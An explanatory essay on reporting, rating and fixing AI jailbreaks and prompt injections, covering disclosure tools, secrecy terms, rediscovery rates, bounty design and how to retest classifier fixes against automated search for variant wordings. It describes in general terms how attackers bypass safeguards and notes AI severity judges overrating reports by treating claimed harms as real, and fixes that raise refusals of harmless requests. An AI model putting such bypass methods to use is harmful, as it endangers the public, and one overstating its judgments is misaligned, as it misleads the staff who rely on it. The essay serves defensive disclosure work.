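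Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts for *FLARE-AI*, and found that organizations don't by default pass on the reports they receive. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models therefore has to contact each company. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that filling in the forms for a dozen organizations could take a day or more.

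Their answer is FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that turns one submission into a standard report for many recipients. It follows a proposal in Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) for a center that would route reports to everyone affected. FLARE-AI can send reports to CERT/CC, a coordination center. Its experts review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue public notes and CVE numbers, the standard catalog numbers for software flaws, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. When it launched in July 2026, FLARE-AI was a demo, and only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports directly from it.

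### Secrecy terms and proposed reforms

Developers have good reason to keep a jailbreak secret until it is fixed, because anyone who reads it can copy it. Anthropic takes this risk seriously enough to pay outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that premature publication could cause serious harm, but they argue that current NDAs protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public.

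Secrecy is harder to justify after a flaw in a hosted model is fixed. Software vendors often need to withhold details for a while after releasing a patch because customers take time to install it, but the developer of a hosted model can update it for everyone at once. Publishing the prompt for a fixed jailbreak could still help attackers find a variant or use the technique on another company's model. The developer could withhold the prompt for those reasons and still disclose that the jailbreak existed, how severe it was and how long the fix took.

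Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers for four changes now:

- NDAs that cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and tell governments and other affected developers.
- A public rubric for severity, detailed enough for an outside expert to apply, ideally with an independent appeal.
- Reporting channels that stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm.
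- Regular sharing of jailbreaks and defenses between companies, with public information on how much they share.

OpenAI has partly met the third request by making its biology program permanent. For the fourth, the Frontier Model Forum has already arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them by one standard, and notify all affected developers and governments at the same time. It would limit how long reports stay secret, pay the finder from a fund that developers support, and publish statistics on how quickly each company fixes its models.

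Most of these reforms make sense whether the attacker is human or automated. A public rubric would reduce disputes more if it specified which to assume, since an outside expert would otherwise have to guess. Simultaneous notification becomes much more valuable if automated attackers are searching several companies' models at once.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets targets for publishing details of flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software. The target is 30 days for Critical and High flaws and 45 days for the rest, or once a patch is out, unless there is a compelling security reason to do otherwise. If a developer applied the same targets to jailbreaks, the publication date could depend on the assumed attacker. A jailbreak rated Medium for a human attacker and High for an automated one would become public 15 days sooner under the automated rating.

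### How long a secret lasts

Secrecy protects users only until somebody else finds the same flaw. Security researchers call this rediscovery, and two 2017 studies tried to measure how common it is in ordinary software. In RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart examined a private collection of more than 200 flaws and estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of them within a year. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris looked for duplicates among more than 4,300 flaws and put the figure at 15 to 20 percent.

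The samples partly explain the gap. The RAND flaws came from people who wanted to keep them secret, and probably included many that were hard to find. Both studies predate language models that could search for flaws, so the figures are useful mainly as history.

The table shows the chance of rediscovery during a secrecy period at the two older rates and at a much faster, invented one, assuming each rate stays constant.

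| Rate of rediscovery | Within 7 days | Within 30 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year (RAND) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 20% a year (upper figure in *Taking Stock*) | 0.4% | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| 50% in 30 days (invented, for widespread automated search) | 15% | 50% | 88% |

A developer who takes 90 days to fix a flaw runs little risk of someone else finding it in that time at either of the older rates, but at the invented rate, someone else would find most flaws before they were fixed.

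Rediscoveries don't arrive at a constant rate. For Android, Herr and colleagues found that the share of vulnerabilities that were rediscovered rose from 13.9 percent after 60 days to 20 percent after 90, but only to a little over 21 percent after 120. People may be examining the same code at the same time, perhaps because of a new version or method. The same could easily happen with AI models, since a new release prompts many people to test it in the same week. The risk in the first days of secrecy would then be higher than the annual average.

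No comparable rate seems to exist for jailbreaks. In one suggestive example from prompt injection, OpenAI's GPT-Red found a new class of attack at about the same time as other researchers. But one case isn't enough to estimate a rate, and people are more likely to notice a shared discovery than a flaw that only one group found.

Developers could estimate the rediscovery rate by counting how often a second person reports the same jailbreak. They would have to count only the time before the fix, because nobody can discover a jailbreak after it stops working. The estimate would be too low, since criminals don't report what they find.

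#### Leaks before a fix

A leak can also end a flaw's secrecy. Suppose researchers report a critical flaw in software that many websites run on, and a rumor about it spreads before the fix is ready. An attacker working by hand might need weeks to find the flaw from the rumor, but one with a search program could immediately start searching the part of the software that the rumor mentions.

Developers who assume a human attacker might release a fix on its planned date. Those who assume an automated attacker have more reason to release it early, even though a rushed patch may break some websites or leave part of the flaw open.

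Website owners who hear a rumor of a flaw can at least limit access to their sites until they have installed the patch. Users of a hosted AI model can't repair its safeguards, so publishing a jailbreak before the fix mostly helps attackers. When others are likely to rediscover a jailbreak, the developer therefore has good reason to fix it sooner, but that likelihood does little to justify early publication. Publishing a prompt injection early can help defenders more, because a company that learns of one can cut off its assistant's access to email or payments while it waits for a fix.

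Developers can also add a temporary block while they work on a proper fix. Anthropic has promised to start doing so as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is in the most severe class, and it is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Its example of that class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. A jailbreak that programs could find within a week might deserve a temporary block long before attackers use it to do that kind of damage.

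### Sorting machine-written reports

Automated search also changes the reports that developers receive. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its bug bounty in January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, he wrote that fewer than one in twenty reports in 2025 had described a real vulnerability, and he blamed much of the burden on the many worthless reports written by AI. But AI agents can also find real vulnerabilities, so developers can't discard every report made with AI's help.

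Anthropic's security bounty requires a working demonstration. Anthropic may close false or theoretical reports from scanners or AI models, and it tells researchers to confirm every flaw before submitting it. A similar rule would work well for jailbreaks, because the developer can run the reported prompt and see what the model does. Such a rule applies equally to human and automated finders and requires the sender to do the checking.

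*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* reports that OpenAI wants safety flaws in its public program to be reproducible at least half of the time, and it considers this standard far too high. An attacker who can easily retry may be satisfied with an attack that works only one time in ten. OpenAI's staff do need some way to rule out flukes, but a reporter could provide that by sending 200 logged attempts with about 20 successes. A program designed with automated attackers in mind would therefore ask for a success rate and a number of attempts instead of setting a minimum rate per attempt.

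#### Paying for duplicates

Bounty programs normally pay only the first finder. OpenAI's biology bounty offered its top reward of $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got all five of its test questions answered. In its security bounty, Anthropic pays for the first reproducible report and pays once for vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause.

Paying only the first person to report a flaw saves money and loses little when people search by hand. If many researchers run similar search programs, they will often find the same flaw within days of each other, and all but one will get nothing. Those who expect to lose the race may submit hasty reports or none at all. The developer then loses independent second reports, which are its best evidence of whether others can find a flaw.

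A developer could pay a small, fixed sum for a duplicate report that includes a record of the tools, cost and number of attempts. Anthropic already pays $100 for some reports that only lead to a change in its documentation. Friends could cheat by sharing a jailbreak and reporting it separately, so the sum would have to stay low, and the developer would need to check that the search records differed.

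#### AI models as severity judges

A developer with too many reports may want an AI model to rate them. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, tested eight language models on 240 reports from the bounty platform Huntr for which the vendor and the researcher had agreed on the CVSS answers. With the best prompts, the models chose the right severity label for 49.58 percent of the reports, compared with 39.17 percent for calling every report Medium. Training a small model on earlier reports raised accuracy to 56.25 percent at most.

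Most of the errors were overratings. Every combination of model and prompt overrated at least 45 percent of the reports. When the prompt included a worked example, no model rated more than one of the 25 Low flaws as Low. A team that relied on these ratings would lose its best way to decide which reports can wait.

Feng and colleagues explain that low ratings are hard for a model to justify because it has to rule out every route to worse harm, and reports rarely contain enough information for that. A high rating needs only one plausible route to serious harm. Researchers usually earn more for severe flaws, so they tend to write about what a flaw "could" lead to. The models treated these possibilities as though they had already happened.

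In one report, a researcher showed that someone could change an account's email address without entering the password. Claude Opus 5.5 inferred that an attacker could take over the whole account, which the researcher hadn't claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. When a rewritten report separated what the researcher had demonstrated from what they had claimed, the same model scored it 4.2.

Yet human raters disagreed about that flaw even more. Its published score was 3.5 in the US national vulnerability database and 8.1 on Huntr. The two scores differed for three of the four reports that Feng and colleagues examined this way, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible. The eight models in the main test are also well behind current ones. Better evidence may come from HackerOne (2026), which is testing Claude Mythos 5 on confirming that flaws are exploitable and on setting priorities.

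If a developer tells an AI judge only to "assume an automated attacker", the judge has to fill in the attacker's budget and tools itself, and models in this study tended to assume the worst case when details were missing. Stating a budget in the instructions would reduce the guesswork, and running an actual search within that budget would reduce it further.

### When a jailbreak counts as fixed

Anthropic addressed the Amazon finding by training a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. In a very small fraction of cases, the model may still give some information, but not enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports the same figures and attributes them to the company.

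The 99 percent figure measures how well the classifier blocks a technique Anthropic had already seen. It doesn't measure how much work an attacker would need to find a different wording that gets through. If attackers work by hand, blocking the known technique may be enough for a while, because the next person has to start again, whereas a program can do so immediately. After OpenAI fixed the universal jailbreaks that AISI had found in GPT-5.6, AISI still expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

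According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic doesn't say how long they searched for variants or what tools they used, so we can't tell from that judgment how much effort an attacker would need.

A more informative retest would have four parts. First, the developer would replay the reported technique, as Anthropic presumably did. Second, it would give a search program the technique and see whether the program could find a variant that still works. Third, it would run the same program without the technique to see whether it could find any jailbreak with the same effect. Finally, it would count how many harmless requests the model now refuses. The invented results below compare two possible fixes, and each of the middle rows covers 20 separate $1,000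 searches.

| Test | Before the fix | Fix A | Fix B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported technique gets through | 90% of requests | 1% | 1% |
| Searches that start from the technique and succeed | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Searches that start from nothing and succeed | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Harmless requests the model refuses | 2% | 3% | 6% |

A developer could truthfully say that either fix blocks 99 percent of the reported attacks, even though Fix A blocks little more than the attack's original wording and a program can get around it almost as easily as before. Fix B works against most variants, but it makes the model refuse twice as many harmless requests as Fix A does. Neither fix does much to stop an attacker who has never heard of the technique, since the difference between 7 and 6 successes could easily be chance.

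Which fix is better depends on the harm. Fix A may be adequate for a jailbreak that gets a model to find ordinary software bugs, since Fix B would hinder many defenders for a modest gain. If a jailbreak unlocks weapon designs, the potential harm is serious enough to justify Fix B's extra refusals.

The second row also helps decide what a researcher can safely publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix. A developer could test such a description before publication by giving the program the exact text. If the program does no better with the text than without it, the developer has little reason to object. If it succeeds much more often, the researcher could remove some detail or wait for a better fix.

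New searches take time, and a developer shouldn't leave a known jailbreak unblocked while it runs them. It could block the reported technique on the first day, then keep the report open until the fix has withstood a search. Outsiders would trust the result more if someone other than the developer ran the search. Anthropic has promised to share new safeguards with the US government for independent testing, which would make this possible, at least for significant jailbreaks.

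### When to re-rate old flaws

If raters assume a human attacker, most ratings can stay the same until a technique becomes public, but if they assume an automated one, a rating may need to change whenever search programs improve. Most open flaws don't need re-rating after every model release, and re-rating all of them that often would take far too much staff time.

Severity ratings are most likely to rise for flaws that would do serious harm but seem hard to find. On the invented version of Anthropic's scale with four points for each axis, a jailbreak that scores 3 for capability gain and 0 for discoverability can gain up to four points if programs become able to find it, while one that already scores 4 for discoverability can't gain any. A developer could therefore keep a short list of unfixed flaws rated low mainly because they take effort to find or use, and run a new search program on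 those first.

Some events should prompt a new rating immediately:

- A second person reports the flaw independently. The zero for discoverability that Anthropic allows a confidential technique is then hard to defend.
- Someone publishes a search program or a new method that works on similar models.
- A widely available model gains the ability that the jailbreak unlocks. The capability gain then shrinks, and the rating may fall.
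- The developer gives the model new powers, such as access to email or payments, which can make an old prompt injection much more harmful.

A new rating should change how the developer handles the flaw. Raising a flaw from Medium to High wastes staff time if the deadline for fixing it stays the same. The new deadline should run from the date of the new rating, because staff couldn't have acted on the new evidence before it existed. A developer could misuse that rule by re-rating a flaw repeatedly to postpone the fix, so a new deadline should never fall later than the old one.

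### When to warn other companies

A company that learns of a jailbreak may realize that it also works on competitors' models. Warning them lets them fix their models, but each recipient might leak the technique. If the company tells 12 others and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking it within 90 days, the chance of at least one leak is about 11 percent.

How much that matters depends on whether someone else will find the technique anyway. The table combines the leak risk with two of the rediscovery rates from earlier.

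| Rate of rediscovery | Chance that someone else has the technique after 90 days, without a warning | With a warning to 12 companies |
|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 5% | 16% |
| 50% in 30 days | 88% | 89% |

At the slower rate, warning everyone triples the chance that attackers learn the technique, so the company might first check which models are vulnerable and tell only their developers. At the faster rate, the warning barely changes that chance, and staying silent leaves other companies' users exposed to a technique that attackers will probably have soon. Automated search therefore makes early warnings much easier to justify.

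Current nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) can hinder such warnings. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it is legally unclear whether a researcher who submits a jailbreak to one of the private bounties may tell a second developer that it also works on that developer's model. The first developer could warn the second, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum, but it has little commercial reason to help a competitor. An explicit exception in the NDA would let the researcher warn the second developer directly.

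Nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model, but companies that run them can respond to a warning by adding their own classifiers or restricting what the model may do. CERT/CC can alert companies that build on a model as well as its original developer. Carnegie Mellon's Lauren McIlvenny, an adviser to FLARE-AI, told the university that a person who reports a problem in one system usually isn't checking whether other vendors' products share it.
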